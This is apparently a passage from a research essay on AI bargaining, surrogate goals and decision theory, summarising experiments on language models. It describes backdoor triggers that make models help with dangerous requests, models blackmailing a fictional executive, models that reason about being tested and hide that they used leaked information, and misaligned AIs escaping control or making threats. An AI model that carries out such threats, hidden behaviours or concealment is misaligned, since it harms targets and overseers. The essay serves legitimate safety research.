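The symbolic game turns each original payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5, so players should make the same choices in both games. If only the first player dares, for instance, the second really concedes and receives a payment of 3. If both dare, a random device makes them crash with a probability of 5/12 and swerve otherwise. This SPI reduces the damage without eliminating it, because cancelling the crash would give the players different incentives from those in the original game.

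In an ordinary game of Chicken where the second player can't concede, payments between the players don't help, but involving an outsider may. The players promise that they will always swerve in reality, and that if both dare in the symbolic game, they will pay 24 to whoever holds a certain security. Other payments between them reproduce the original payoffs. They sell the security beforehand and share the proceeds. If a buyer thinks each player will dare with probability 1/6, the security is worth up to 2/3. When both dare, each player still ends up at −9, apart from its share of the sale, but nobody crashes.

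This is an attractive way to deal with threats of suffering, since a payment to an outsider would replace the harm. But agents must have enough to pay, and their losses may be far greater than anything they own. The sale of the security also must not influence how they play.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three options per player to nine. The symbolic games with payments made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. Because the payoffs were random, these results are weak evidence of how often SPIs would be available in actual threats. Payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which SPI to use, while SPIs that change delegates' goals, as surrogate goals do, tended to produce easier bargaining problems.

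### How AIs could lose the option

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs would probably use SPIs even if nobody prepared for this, since all sides can gain. But an AI could rule out SPIs before it understands them, for example by binding its successor to carry out a threat no matter what. The pressure to commit early makes such mistakes more likely. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk plan to test whether current models endorse such commitments.

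An AI can also leave the option open while removing others' reasons to use it. If surrogate goals work only when an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments, an AI that first commits to a demand may be too late. Others may suspect that it demanded more because it expected a surrogate goal to protect it. Agents might also keep the option but not use it before a war starts.

A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, because an AI that freely rewrites its goals would be hard to keep aligned. DiGiovanni describes a case where a war between AIs has wiped out humanity, so the surviving AI can't get approval to adopt a surrogate goal for its later conflicts. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult humans, and thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.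 But the AI would have to judge whether the exception applied, so developers would need to word it narrowly. It might be safer to let the AI adopt a concession-equivalent policy without changing its values, provided others could verify the policy.

How much such a ban matters depends on the AI's decision theory. Suppose Bob threatens to make a platinum sphere unless an AI gives up 10. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent with only its original goals would rather let him make the sphere. Bob foresees this, so he threatens something the agent cares about instead. The agent therefore has to change its goals or bind itself before Bob chooses his threat. Baumann points out that an updateless agent needs no such change, because it will respond to sphere threats as though spheres mattered if that is the best policy. A ban on changing values would then not stop it from redirecting threats to spheres.

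Updatelessness could also help when a threatener has already examined the AI and chosen what to threaten. A CDT agent that adopts a surrogate goal at that point is too late to influence the threatener, but an updateless agent's policy could already have redirected the threat. Acausal reasoning could in this way reduce the harm from executed threats, even if it makes an AI more willing to carry out threats of its own.

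But an AI that becomes updateless before it has thought about SPIs might settle on a policy that excludes them. How an agent's view of decision theory affects its willingness to use SPIs is still an open question. DiGiovanni notes, citing Cooper and colleagues, that such views are not self-correcting, so the attitudes of early AIs and their developers could influence whether later AIs use SPIs.

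## What experiments on language models show

Researchers have studied parts of this question in language models by asking models which decision theory they favor, changing those views through training, observing bad traits spread from one kind of behavior to others, and testing how models respond to threats.

### Which decision theory models favor

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of them. According to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers and test competence. The other 130 test attitudes, for example by asking what to do in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the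 closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is evidence that the $1,000,000 is inside. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what the closed box already contains.

The best models answer nearly all of DTBench's competence questions correctly. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right, compared with 40% for random guessing. This is some reassurance for anyone worried that an AI will half-understand acausal reasoning and commit itself rashly. But the competence questions cover only points that experts agree on, which excludes the hard questions about commitment races. Cooper and colleagues also test whether models can judge conceptual arguments and hold consistent beliefs about such topics. On an index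 that combines these tests with DTBench, the best model scores 73.6, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91.

As models have become more capable, their stated views have moved away from CDT. In early 2026, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reported tests of models including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 on Newcomb's problem and the Smoking Lesion problem. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Simple versions of EDT advise against smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, while CDT and functional decision theory (FDT) recommend smoking if you enjoy it. The models take one box and smoke, as FDT recommends. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a probability puzzle.) A 2026 post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, reported that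 two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 attempts.

If models acted on FDT, they would be firmer than EDT agents, both as threateners and as targets. But it isn't clear that they would, and the measurements of their attitudes have flaws. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* points out that some of DTBench's attitude questions don't isolate the attitude they are meant to measure. In one, an AI assistant notices that a learning program will produce an agent that behaves more like CDT than EDT, and the model is asked whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. DTBench counts this as a CDT answer, although someone who favors EDT could easily give it too. Questions like this make models look less sympathetic to EDT than they are.

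### How training changes these views

The 2021 result by Bell and colleagues implies that a common type of reinforcement learning favors the choices a CDT agent would make. The Kimi post tests whether such training also changes a model's abstract views on decision theory.

The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 versions of the game and scored each attempt by the average number of points it would get against the other 15. Training then reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for their group of 16.

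Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator faces seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07. Each defector faces eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though all 16 would get 1 each if they cooperated and nothing if they defected. Training improves the model's choice while holding the other copies' choices fixed, much as a CDT agent does.

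After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterward.

The new view was fragile, however. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, Kimi never answered yes, even after training. Its reasoning suggests that, while working through the question, it came to agree with most of the forum's users that cooperation is rational.

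The researchers doubt that companies will train models on games this close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. They expect the pressure toward CDT to be weaker in more general settings and think later training might easily override it. In a comment on the post, one of DTBench's developers takes the opposite trend among leading models as a sign that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but it doesn't give a good estimate of the effect's size in practice, and it didn't measure threats.

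Developers who wanted cooperation could instead reward each copy with the pair's total score. Mutual cooperation then earns 2, a mixed pair earns 1, and mutual defection earns 0. A commenter thought this would probably push models toward EDT or FDT, since these are the main theories models already know that recommend cooperating with a twin. But a model could also learn to care about its copy's points, and a CDT agent that cares about the total will cooperate too. Such a model might threaten others less often simply because it had become kinder.

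Evolution strategies, a different method discussed under the post, seem more dangerous. They make random changes to a model's weights and favor the changes that score well. One commenter argued that they could teach a model to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him once you reach town. The trainer can estimate how likely each altered model is to pay and base the rescue on that estimate, so models that pay score higher. An EDT agent wouldn't pay after the rescue, so this training would instill something closer to updatelessness.

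The same method could teach a model to carry out threats. If simulated targets concede only to models they predict will punish refusal, models that punish can score higher than those that back down. A developer using such games to teach reliable cooperation would therefore have to make sure none of them rewarded extortion.

A capable AI might not correct a mistaken decision theory by itself. A CDT agent has a reason to change how it makes decisions only in ways that influence other agents, so it might start cooperating with agents that can examine it but not with distant ones that never will. Commenters on the Kimi post call the resulting agent "son-of-CDT", and one of them expects that commercial incentives won't push AIs further. If so, companies might produce AIs that coordinate well with one another but reject evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

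Another commenter wondered whether Kimi would return to its old views if it learned how training had changed them. Telling Kimi about the training would be an easy first test of whether such influences last.

### Traits that spread, and traits that stay hidden

Teaching a model to bargain could also change how it behaves in other contexts. The models that became malicious after learning to write insecure code are an example of emergent misalignment, in which the effects of training on a narrow kind of bad behavior spread to other contexts. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since found the same effect after training on examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how it is scored, and even after training on data that contains no misaligned behavior. Developers therefore can't assume that harmless-looking examples of tough negotiation are safe to train on, though these findings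 don't show that such examples make models cruel.

More direct evidence may come from the Center's work on whether reinforcement learning in purely competitive games leads to spite more generally. The Center said in its review of 2025 that it had done this work but not yet published it.

The proposal to improve misaligned AIs also assumes that training can shape behavior that developers never see. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes a test of this assumption, motivated partly by the idea that a misaligned AI might do less damage if it practiced ECL. In a first experiment, Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to respond to a trigger phrase with "MEOW MEOW MEOW", then trained it to write in lowercase when the trigger was absent. The second round of training sometimes erased the hidden behavior. In one version the behavior survived, but the model meowed in lowercase about half the time, which it had never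 done before.

The main experiment used three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Stastny and colleagues trained each one to help with dangerous requests, such as how to make a bomb, only when a trigger was present. Then, without the trigger, they trained it to prefer refusing over giving a useless answer, and a useless answer over a helpful one. Ordinary safety training, which only taught refusal, barely affected what the models did when the trigger was present. Training on this ranking made the most harmful answers much less common, though it didn't eliminate them. It also made the models refuse somewhat less often, but they rarely gave useful help when they complied.

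This result is encouraging for attempts to make misaligned AIs less harmful, but the training may have worked partly by disrupting the hidden behavior, not by giving the models milder preferences. Ryan Greenblatt suggested a comparison in which the models learn to rank refusals in German between ordinary refusals and harmful answers. That shouldn't teach a model to do less harm when it complies. Stastny still expected it to work quite well, because training a model on text it would otherwise be very unlikely to produce can have far-reaching effects. An AI that deliberately hid its goals might also respond differently from a model in which researchers had installed a trigger.

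### Models as targets of threats

In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models blackmailed a fictional executive, which is evidence that models can issue threats. Much of the danger depends on the separate question of whether a model would carry out a threat after the target refused, when doing so would gain it nothing.

Oesterheld and colleagues studied models as targets of threats. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with several versions. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In one version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumors about the restaurant. In another, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers tried to give models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned, so that the models would concede to the burning threat exactly as often as they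 had conceded to the rumor threat. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the results are for older models.

In the preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because pointless threats are rare in training text, where someone who makes a strange threat usually has a reason to think it will work.

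A model with the second tendency in effect has a surrogate goal in every situation, since a threatener can get the same concession by threatening something harmless. But it would also be very easy to exploit, because a threatener could threaten something that takes almost no effort to do. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote their prompts to suppress both tendencies, so the main experiment is weak evidence about how models respond to threats by default.

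The researchers compared several ways of giving a model the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea. Another was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the responses it should give. A third method split the task into steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first checked whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario, replacing that threat with the corresponding ordinary one. It then responded to the rewritten scenario in a conversation that didn't mention the surrogate goal. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

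The researchers also tested language models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to see whether the surrogate goal interfered with other decisions.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Approximate change in non-threat decisions, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | closest | 9 |
| Separate steps | close second | at most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
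| Prompt, with written reasoning | much worse | just over 5 |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | much worse | over 10 |

The method with separate steps looks best overall, though only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. The method is also weaker as a way to limit harm after developers lose control, because the surrogate goal is in the software around the model, and a misaligned model that escaped would run without it. Fine-tuning puts the behavior into the model itself, but it had larger side effects in this experiment.

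A surrogate goal works only if the AI's responses to threats against it closely match its responses to ordinary threats. A mean squared error of 0.001 on the measure used by Oesterheld and colleagues corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. In one version of the platinum-sphere example, a difference of 1 percentage point was enough to make the threatener go back to threatening suffering.

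The scenarios were also simpler than real bargaining. A model could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might answer a negative advertising campaign with a positive one. The equivalent response to burning money is unclear. Since no threatener took part, the experiment didn't test whether threateners would believe that a target had the surrogate goal and threaten that goal instead.

### Reasoning about commitments

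A model can learn to respond correctly to surrogate threats without understanding why anyone would want it to, but that understanding becomes important when an AI has to decide whether to bind itself in a new situation. DiGiovanni reports that, anecdotally, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when they have a lot of background material. They nonetheless have excellent scores on DTBench, so knowing what each decision theory recommends doesn't seem to make a model good at judging unfamiliar bargaining arrangements.

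The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to measure this more systematically. It will test whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, even at a user's request. It will also look for models that misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI, treat disputed questions as settled, or make a high-stakes decision without looking for alternatives when they have time. The tests would start with ordinary conversations, then move to agents that negotiate through subagents, and then to simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy and Project Kahn. The Center also hopes to show that simple measures, such as giving a model material about SPIs, improve its behavior.

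DiGiovanni thinks that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts. Even rare failures could matter, because an AI can permanently rule out an SPI with a single binding commitment.

### An experiment on cooperation and threats

None of these experiments trained a model toward acausal cooperation and then measured its threats. To do so, researchers could start with one model and train separate versions of it:

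- one that cooperates when the other side's choice is correlated with its own;
- one that is generous to everyone, whether or not their choices are correlated;
- one that follows CDT, trained as in the Kimi experiment;
- one that receives equally unusual training on something irrelevant, because Stastny's results suggest that unusual training can have effects of its own.

Before testing threats, the researchers would need to check what each version had learned. Both the acausal cooperator and the generous model should cooperate with copies of themselves, but only the generous model should cooperate with an opponent that chooses at random. Without this check, the researchers couldn't tell whether a fall in threats came from acausal reasoning or from generosity.

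Each version would then play the threatener, deciding whether to make a threat, how much harm to threaten and, if the target refused, whether to give up something to carry out the threat. The decision after a refusal tells us most about the model's motives, because different motives predict different choices. The table assumes that a policy of punishing refusals is worthwhile whenever it can influence targets.

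| Situation after a refusal | CDT agent | Updateless agent | Vengeful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future targets will learn what the threatener does | punishes | punishes | punishes |
| Nobody will learn, but this target could predict the threatener's policy | backs down | punishes | punishes |
| Nobody will learn, and this target couldn't predict the policy | backs down | backs down | punishes |

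If training in acausal cooperation increases punishment only in the second situation, the model has probably generalized toward updatelessness. If punishment also increases in the third situation, the training may have made the model vengeful, or the model may have misunderstood what the target could predict. The researchers could distinguish between these two explanations by asking the model what the target knew.

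The models should also play the target of threats, since acausal reasoning might make them easier to extort. Each scenario could have a version in which the model can never contact the threatener, to test whether a model that cooperates acausally gives in more often than one that follows causal decision theory.

Counting only the threats that a model makes can hide an increase in the harm it does. Suppose half of all targets refuse. If a model makes 100 threats and carries out 10% of those that are refused, it carries out 5. If training reduces its threats to 40 but leads it to carry out 90% of those that are refused, it carries out 18.

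To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often threats are carried out after a refusal, the experiment would need about 430 independent scenarios for each version of the model. Sampling the same 101 scenarios repeatedly would be a poor substitute. Very low concession rates are even harder to verify. To deter threats that take almost nothing to carry out, a model might have to concede less than 0.1% of the time, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 refusals in a row. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, since the result of a single run could be a fluke.

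### From current models to later ones

The mechanism in the Kimi experiment is the easiest finding to extend to later systems, because it follows from how the learning algorithm assigns credit, not from a particular model. Training more capable AIs in the same way should push them toward CDT-like choices in similar games. Any effect on their general views is much less certain, because those views also depend on the text they were trained on and the rest of their training.

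Models in experiments on threats may also behave differently when they think researchers are testing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. The way a test describes an action can also affect how models behave. When Anthropic told Claude models that using leaked information was cheating, the models became less likely to mention having used it. A model might similarly avoid an action when a test calls it a threat but choose the same action when the test calls it a negotiating policy.

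Current models can't irrevocably bind powerful successors or simulate distant civilizations in detail, so researchers can test acausal extortion only by asking models what they would do in a hypothetical case. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear how well evidence about bargaining in current AIs will apply to future ones.

A bad result from the proposed experiment would be more informative than a good one. If training a model to cooperate with its copies also made it punish refusals that no one would ever hear about, developers would know that such training can produce both dispositions. If the model made no threats, they would still have to find out whether it had rejected threats, recognized the test, or failed to see how a threat could benefit it.

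## Does encouraging acausal cooperation lower or raise the risk on net?

Since nobody has yet trained a model toward acausal cooperation and then measured its threats, any answer for now rests on arguments and rough estimates. It also depends on what developers would actually do. Researchers often discuss four interventions together:

- making an AI favor evidential decision theory (EDT) or evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL);
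- making it better at decision theory without steering it toward any view;
- removing spite;
- keeping safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) available to it.

An AI could be free of spite and still reject evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). It could also accept ECL and still commit to a threat before it has heard of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). So an argument for reducing spite, encouraging ECL or teaching SPIs is not necessarily an argument for the other two, though they are easy to confuse.

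### Fewer threats, but more follow-through

Training an AI to favor acausal cooperation could lead it to make fewer threats but carry out more of them. Suppose that without this training, an AI would make 100 threats, targets would refuse half, and the AI would carry out half of those, or 25. Suppose that with the training, it makes 30% fewer threats but carries out 90% of the ones that targets refuse. It then makes 70 threats, targets refuse 35, and it carries out 31.5 on average, which is 26% more than before. In this example, the training reduces the number of executed threats only if the AI carries out less than about 71% (0.5/0.7) of refused threats.

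This break-even point depends on how often the AI would have followed through without the training:

| Follow-through without the training | Break-even follow-through if threats fall by 30% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 100% |

A causal decision theory (CDT) agent that can't bind itself starts near the top of the table, where a small rise in follow-through outweighs the fall in threats. An AI that can easily build a device to punish refusal starts at the bottom or beyond, where the training can't increase the number of executed threats. Increased follow-through is therefore most worrying for AIs that otherwise couldn't make credible threats. As models have become more capable, their stated views have moved away from CDT. If they come to act on a theory that recommends punishing refusal, their follow-through might be high before anyone teaches them about ECL.

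The calculation assumes no change in the share of threats that targets refuse, the suffering from each executed threat, or anything other agents do to the AI, but all of these would probably change. If targets noticed that the AI had become more reliable, they would concede more often, and a fall in refusals from 50% to just under 40% would cancel the rise. The AI might also threaten less harm once targets believed it, and total suffering would fall if each executed threat caused at least 21% less suffering.

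Threats against the AI count too. Suppose other agents would have executed 20 threats against it, bringing the total to 45. If the training reduced these threats to 13, the total would fall slightly, to 44.5. But if the training made the AI easier to extort from a distance, others might threaten it more often, and the total would rise further.

### The sign of each intervention

Of the four, steering an AI toward EDT or ECL is the one where it's least clear whether the risk goes up or down. Much of the case for restraint depends on correlation between agents with different values, and DiGiovanni thinks that correlation is probably weak. But an EDT agent's reason to punish refusal can come from correlation with agents who share its values, which is more plausible. ECL at least gives an AI a reason to count other agents' losses, so teaching EDT without it seems worse than teaching both.

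Steering is also a kind of early commitment by the developers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* gives delegating to successors trained to follow a particular decision theory as an example of a partial commitment. Developers who steer an AI this way fix part of its bargaining behavior before they know whom it will bargain with, much like AIs that rush to commit in a commitment race.

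The net effect of teaching an AI to reason well about decision theory is less clear. It should make careless commitments less likely and help the AI tell threats from trades, but it would also help an AI with bad goals extort others. In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Nguyen considers making AIs wiser most important if humans stay in control, and finds it unclear whether doing so would help or harm if they don't. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a related concern about improving conceptual reasoning in general. It is developing a benchmark for how well AIs can do research on SPIs, and DiGiovanni says the default plan is to use it internally instead of giving it to AI companies as a training target.

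Teaching the basics may also bring little further benefit, because the best models already correctly answer nearly all the decision theory questions that have agreed answers. They still need better judgment in unfamiliar bargaining situations, where developers can't easily tell good reasoning from bad.

Removing spite looks better. If it reduces follow-through from 50% to 40% and changes nothing else, executed threats fall from 25 to 20. It might, however, make a formerly certain punisher only somewhat credible, and somewhat credible threats did the most harm in an earlier example. But spite also makes agents prefer greater harms and reject deals they would otherwise accept, which is another reason to remove it. An aligned AI might be slightly easier to exploit without spite, but that loss seems modest by comparison. Nguyen adds that the same techniques might make it harder for people to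 use a human-controlled AI for spiteful purposes.

Keeping SPIs available mainly affects the suffering per executed threat. Suppose AIs became more aggressive because they expected SPIs to protect them, and executed threats doubled. Suffering would still fall if more than half of all executed threats hit harmless targets such as platinum spheres. But the rest could hit agents who had never agreed to an SPI.

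Asking AI companies not to rule out SPIs is also less controversial than asking them to implement them, as DiGiovanni notes. Researchers may be able to use AIs they don't fully trust for some of the research on SPIs, because SPIs benefit every party and a misaligned AI therefore has no clear reason to sabotage it.

### Where researchers disagree

Nguyen tends to think that more acausal cooperation would be good whether or not humans keep control of AI. Part of the case for acting early is that developers can influence an uncontrolled AI only before it takes control. Even if humans keep control, the conclusions their civilization reaches about decision theory may depend on where it starts. Training can also shift a model's views on decision theory without anyone intending it, so doing nothing isn't neutral.

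Developers also don't need to know which distant agents exist or what they want. Nguyen and Aldred argue that an AI could be a good citizen of "acausal society", which would plausibly benefit many agents whose values differ from ours. Other civilizations might also try to benefit a wide range of agents, and some of them would then benefit our values.

Still, Nguyen would rather improve AIs' competence than push them toward particular views. Preparing AIs for difficult philosophy in general would achieve the most if it worked, but Nguyen expects it to be the hardest. Steering them toward specific conclusions is probably the easiest, and might be a last resort.

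Some people who have thought hard about acausal cooperation think that making future AIs practice ECL would be very beneficial and is reasonably tractable. Nguyen points out that no single report investigates the case for this in depth. The argument is also about benefits to other agents in general, not specifically about reducing suffering from threats. If 99 out of 100 civilizations each gained 1 from better trade and the last lost 1,000 to an executed threat, most would be better off, but the total would fall by 901.

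Finnveden is more hesitant about misaligned AI. Finnveden thinks sympathy for ECL might lead such an AI to trade with distant civilizations instead of fighting them. It might even lead the AI to spare humans, but only if some distant agents specifically value the survival of civilizations like ours. The trade would also help the AI achieve its own goals, and it is unclear whether that is good. ECL gives us a reason to care about those goals only if our decisions are evidence about what distant misaligned AIs do. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about those AIs than about evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours.

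These doubts make both the direction and the size of the effect uncertain. An AI that trades skillfully gains resources, which it might use to threaten civilizations whose values we share. There may also be vulnerable AIs elsewhere that anyone with enough skill can manipulate from a distance, in which case we would have trained another competitor for control of them. Even for aligned AI, Finnveden would leave most of these questions to future actors, who will know much more about which values exist elsewhere.

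The Center on Long-Term Risk looks for unambiguous mistakes to correct instead of trying to change how models bargain in general. One reason is that, as DiGiovanni warns, even an intervention meant only to keep SPIs available could have "large and negative off-target effects". Correcting a clear mistake doesn't require a view about how firm an AI should be or what counts as a fair deal.

That seems the most cautious of the approaches, but narrow training can have broad effects, as it did in the models that became malicious after learning to write insecure code. Clear mistakes may also account for only a small part of the danger, since two AIs can reason without any obvious error and still make incompatible demands.

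Nguyen and Finnveden disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen mostly describes what AIs should ideally be like, whereas Finnveden doubts that we can tell which changes would improve an AI that is already misaligned. Someone could accept both views and conclude that developers should prefer competence to steering while they are in control, and should be reluctant to promote ECL as a safeguard against losing control.

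### Weight and sign

On a related question, Finnveden estimates in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* that ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times as important to improve how misaligned AIs treat distant civilizations.

The estimate comes from a choice between benefiting our own values by *x* units and benefiting the values of a randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. The overlap between our values and those of civilization *i* is *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the average overlap is *f*. Without ECL, we care about the random civilization only to the extent that its values match ours, so benefiting it by 1 unit is worth *f* units to us on average.

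ECL adds the evidence our choice gives about other civilizations. Write *c*<sub>*i*</sub> for the probability that civilization *i* makes the matching choice because of this correlation. If those civilizations benefit themselves, we gain *x* Σ*c*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub>. If they each benefit a random civilization, we gain *f* Σ*c*<sub>*i*</sub>. Comparing the two shows that ECL multiplies the relative value of helping others by

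Σ*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ*c*<sub>*i*</sub>*v*<sub>*i*</sub> = 1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*.

Here *a* is our average correlation with other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with ours, and *b* is the same average weighted by lack of overlap.

To estimate *f*, Finnveden gives himself a one-third chance of ending up with fairly simple values, such as a concern for pleasure, which a third of evolved civilizations might share. Otherwise he expects to have complex values and to care about a benefit to a random civilization 10% as much as one to his own values. Together these make *f* about 18%. He also guesses that *b*/*a* is a third. With these estimates, the multiplier is about 2.5, so a benefit to a random civilization is worth about 45% as much as the same benefit to our own values, up from 18%. He thinks adding cooperation with distant misaligned AIs would at most double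 this importance.

Finnveden calls the inputs terrible, and *b*/*a* is especially doubtful. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, *b*/*a* is close to zero and the multiplier is close to 1. A commenter objected that one of the discussions Finnveden cites on this question supports acting as if we correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of us, but that such agents might still share our values.

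Whatever the multiplier is, it applies to harms as well as benefits. ECL makes it about 2.5 times as important whether an intervention leads an AI to treat distant civilizations better or leads to more executed threats against them. Finnveden also doesn't assess how important such interventions were before accounting for ECL. He lists making a misaligned AI sympathetic to ECL as a possible intervention, but does not assess it in that essay.

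The weight can still decide whether an intervention is worthwhile when it helps some and hurts others. Suppose removing spite from an AI loses 1 unit for our values, through worse deals, and gains 3 units for a random civilization. That gain is worth about 0.5 units to us without ECL, which makes the change a net loss, and about 1.4 with ECL, which makes it worthwhile. But we would first need to know that the random civilization gains.

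### Comparing cooperation work with alignment

A quantitative model can also show which uncertainties matter most. Soto (2024) uses one in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* to compare three uses of effort: making an AI more likely to share our values, making an AI with our values better at cooperating, and making an AI with other values better at cooperating. The model can represent AIs competing on Earth, AIs from different planets that meet in space, or agents that never interact causally. Most of it replicates unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook.

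Soto sorts agents by whether they share our values and whether they are cooperative. Bargaining can go as well as possible for the agents with our values, which is worth *U*<sub>good</sub>, or as badly as possible, which is worth *U*<sub>bad</sub>. If *b* now stands for how well bargaining goes on a scale from 0 to 1, the total is

*U* = *b* *U*<sub>good</sub> + (1 − *b*) *U*<sub>bad</sub>.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, *U*<sub>good</sub> is 100, *U*<sub>bad</sub> is −50, and an AI has a 40% chance of being misaligned. Some work would make a misaligned AI 5 percentage points more likely to be cooperative, and *b* is 0.1 higher if the AI is cooperative. The work is worth 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 150, or 0.3. The table shows how this value changes when one input changes.

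| Change | Value of the work |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| The chance of misalignment is 10% | 0.075 |
| The worst outcome is −500 | 1.2 |
| The AI never affects agents with our values | 0 |
| The "cooperative" AI lowers *b* by 0.02 | −0.06 |

The third row shows why someone who is very worried about executed threats might value cooperation work highly even if catastrophes are unlikely. But with the same large stakes, the loss in the last row would grow from −0.06 to −0.24.

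Nguyen and Finnveden are unsure whether teaching acausal cooperation belongs in the last row. Soto's model can't resolve this, because Soto defines cooperation work as increasing the gains from trade and reducing the losses from conflict, which makes it beneficial by definition. The model can help people decide how much effort to put into cooperation once they know what promotes it.

Soto also tried including ECL. If we work on cooperation, that is some evidence that similar civilizations do too. But their effort is limited, so it is also evidence that they do less of other work. Soto approximated this roughly by counting each unit of evidence for one type of work as half a unit against each of the other two. Small correlations affected the results less than Soto had expected, though in many cases they determined the outcome of the comparison.

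The least well-grounded inputs seemed to be how good or bad the outcomes are and how well bargaining goes by default. Soto found that strong opinions about some inputs, such as how AIs come to have their values, could change the conclusions drastically. With even moderately wide uncertainty, cooperation work was competitive with alignment work. This supports doing some research on cooperation, but it isn't evidence that a particular decision theory makes AIs cooperate.

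### Who would threaten whom with suffering

Soto judges outcomes by our values in general. For suffering in particular, it also matters which side cares about it, because a threat to cause suffering works only against those who care about it.

| | The other side cares about suffering | The other side is indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI cares about suffering** | Each could threaten the other with it, but has a reason not to | The other side could threaten the AI with it |
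| **The AI is indifferent** | The AI could threaten the other side with it | Neither gains by threatening it |

If humans keep control, their AI will probably care about suffering, at least on their behalf. The main danger is then that others will threaten it. Teaching it EDT could expose it to distant threats that a CDT agent would ignore, so it matters a great deal that the AI is competent, particularly at recognizing extortion. The humans can also delay a decision about ECL while they keep studying the question. Nguyen thinks SPIs are most valuable in this situation, because the AI that uses them receives a large share of the benefit.

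If the AI is misaligned and indifferent to suffering, the risk depends on how often it threatens compassionate agents and whether it carries out the threats, so the break-even calculation applies almost directly. Removing spite also helps most in this case, because nobody could correct the AI afterward. SPIs could still help if the misaligned AI accepts them when it deals with agents that share our values or care about suffering.

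Overlap with our values therefore has a mixed effect. If the civilizations an AI meets resemble us, we have more reason to want them treated well, and the AI has more reason to threaten them with suffering. If it meets only other indifferent AIs, they may fight over resources, but they have no reason to threaten each other with suffering. They might still cause suffering for other reasons.

The effect of acausal cooperation also depends on how powerful the other side is. It adds little when a misaligned AI faces strong, well-informed rivals, because their ability to refuse credibly or retaliate already gives the AI reason for restraint. When the AI's neighbors are weak, acausal cooperation could be the only source of restraint, but it works only if the AI cares about distant places and sees its choices as evidence about what agents with different values will do. So this kind of cooperation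 could help most where it depends on the most doubtful assumptions.

### Can anyone assign a sign?

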